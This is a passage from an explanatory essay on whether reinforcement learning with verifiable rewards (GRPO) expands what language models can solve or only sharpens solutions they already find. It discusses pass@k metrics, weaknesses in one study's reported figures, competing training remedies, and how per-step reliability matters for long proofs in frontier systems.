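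On this account, the loss comes from learning from small samples, not from the RL objective. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the ideal policy would raise the method's probability from 1% to about 60%. If small samples are the cause, larger groups should help. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of rollouts from 8 to 32, pass@128 did improve slightly, though the starting model still did better in the end.

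Zhou's measurements are much less convincing than the paper's argument. The paper reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 vulnerable problems but only 201 problems of all kinds, which is impossible if both figures cover the same set of problems. On two tests, its pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the starting model and one GRPO run also match those published by Yue and colleagues to the first decimal place, although the paper describes its scores as new measurements from a run of a different length.

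The proposed remedy also conflicts with the overtraining analysis. Zhou applies RL only to problems that the starting model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the rest. Chen and colleagues do nearly the opposite and put most of the training on problems with no successful attempts. Both report a higher pass@256 than ordinary GRPO. Comparing the two methods on the same model and data would show whether it matters more to protect rare solutions or to stop reinforcing common ones. Methods that widen exploration are a third option.

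### What a higher pass@k is worth

Pass@256 is the same for a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts as for one it solves every time. This suits tasks with a reliable checker, such as a test suite or a proof checker, which can pick out the correct answer. Someone asking for medical advice can't use a correct answer mixed in with 255 wrong ones, so the gain in pass@1 matters much more to them.

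Large gains can also barely show in pass@$k$ when $k$ is high. If RL raises a success rate from 0.4% to 50%, pass@1024 rises only from 98% to 100%, but the average number of attempts needed to succeed falls from 250 to 2. The scoring rule also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer from any box in the response, the starting model's scores rose on every test, so some of its apparent failures had come from how it presented its answers.

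### From small models to frontier systems

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of RL with verifiable rewards use models with up to 32 billion parameters, because larger runs cost too much. RL might find more or fewer new solutions in frontier systems than in these models. A stronger pretrained model may already contain more rare solutions, which leaves RL less to discover. But broader training, more computation and tool use would give RL more chances to build new ones. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways forward.

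In 2026, frontier systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures. They can't have copied the proofs, because nobody had written them. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the pretrained models might have been able to produce the same proofs without RL. To find out how much RL contributed, researchers would have to give the pretrained models the same tools, computation and human guidance. Outsiders can't do this, and the developers have disclosed little about how they trained these systems.

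RL may still be important for such work despite the small-model results. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed more than once in three attempts.
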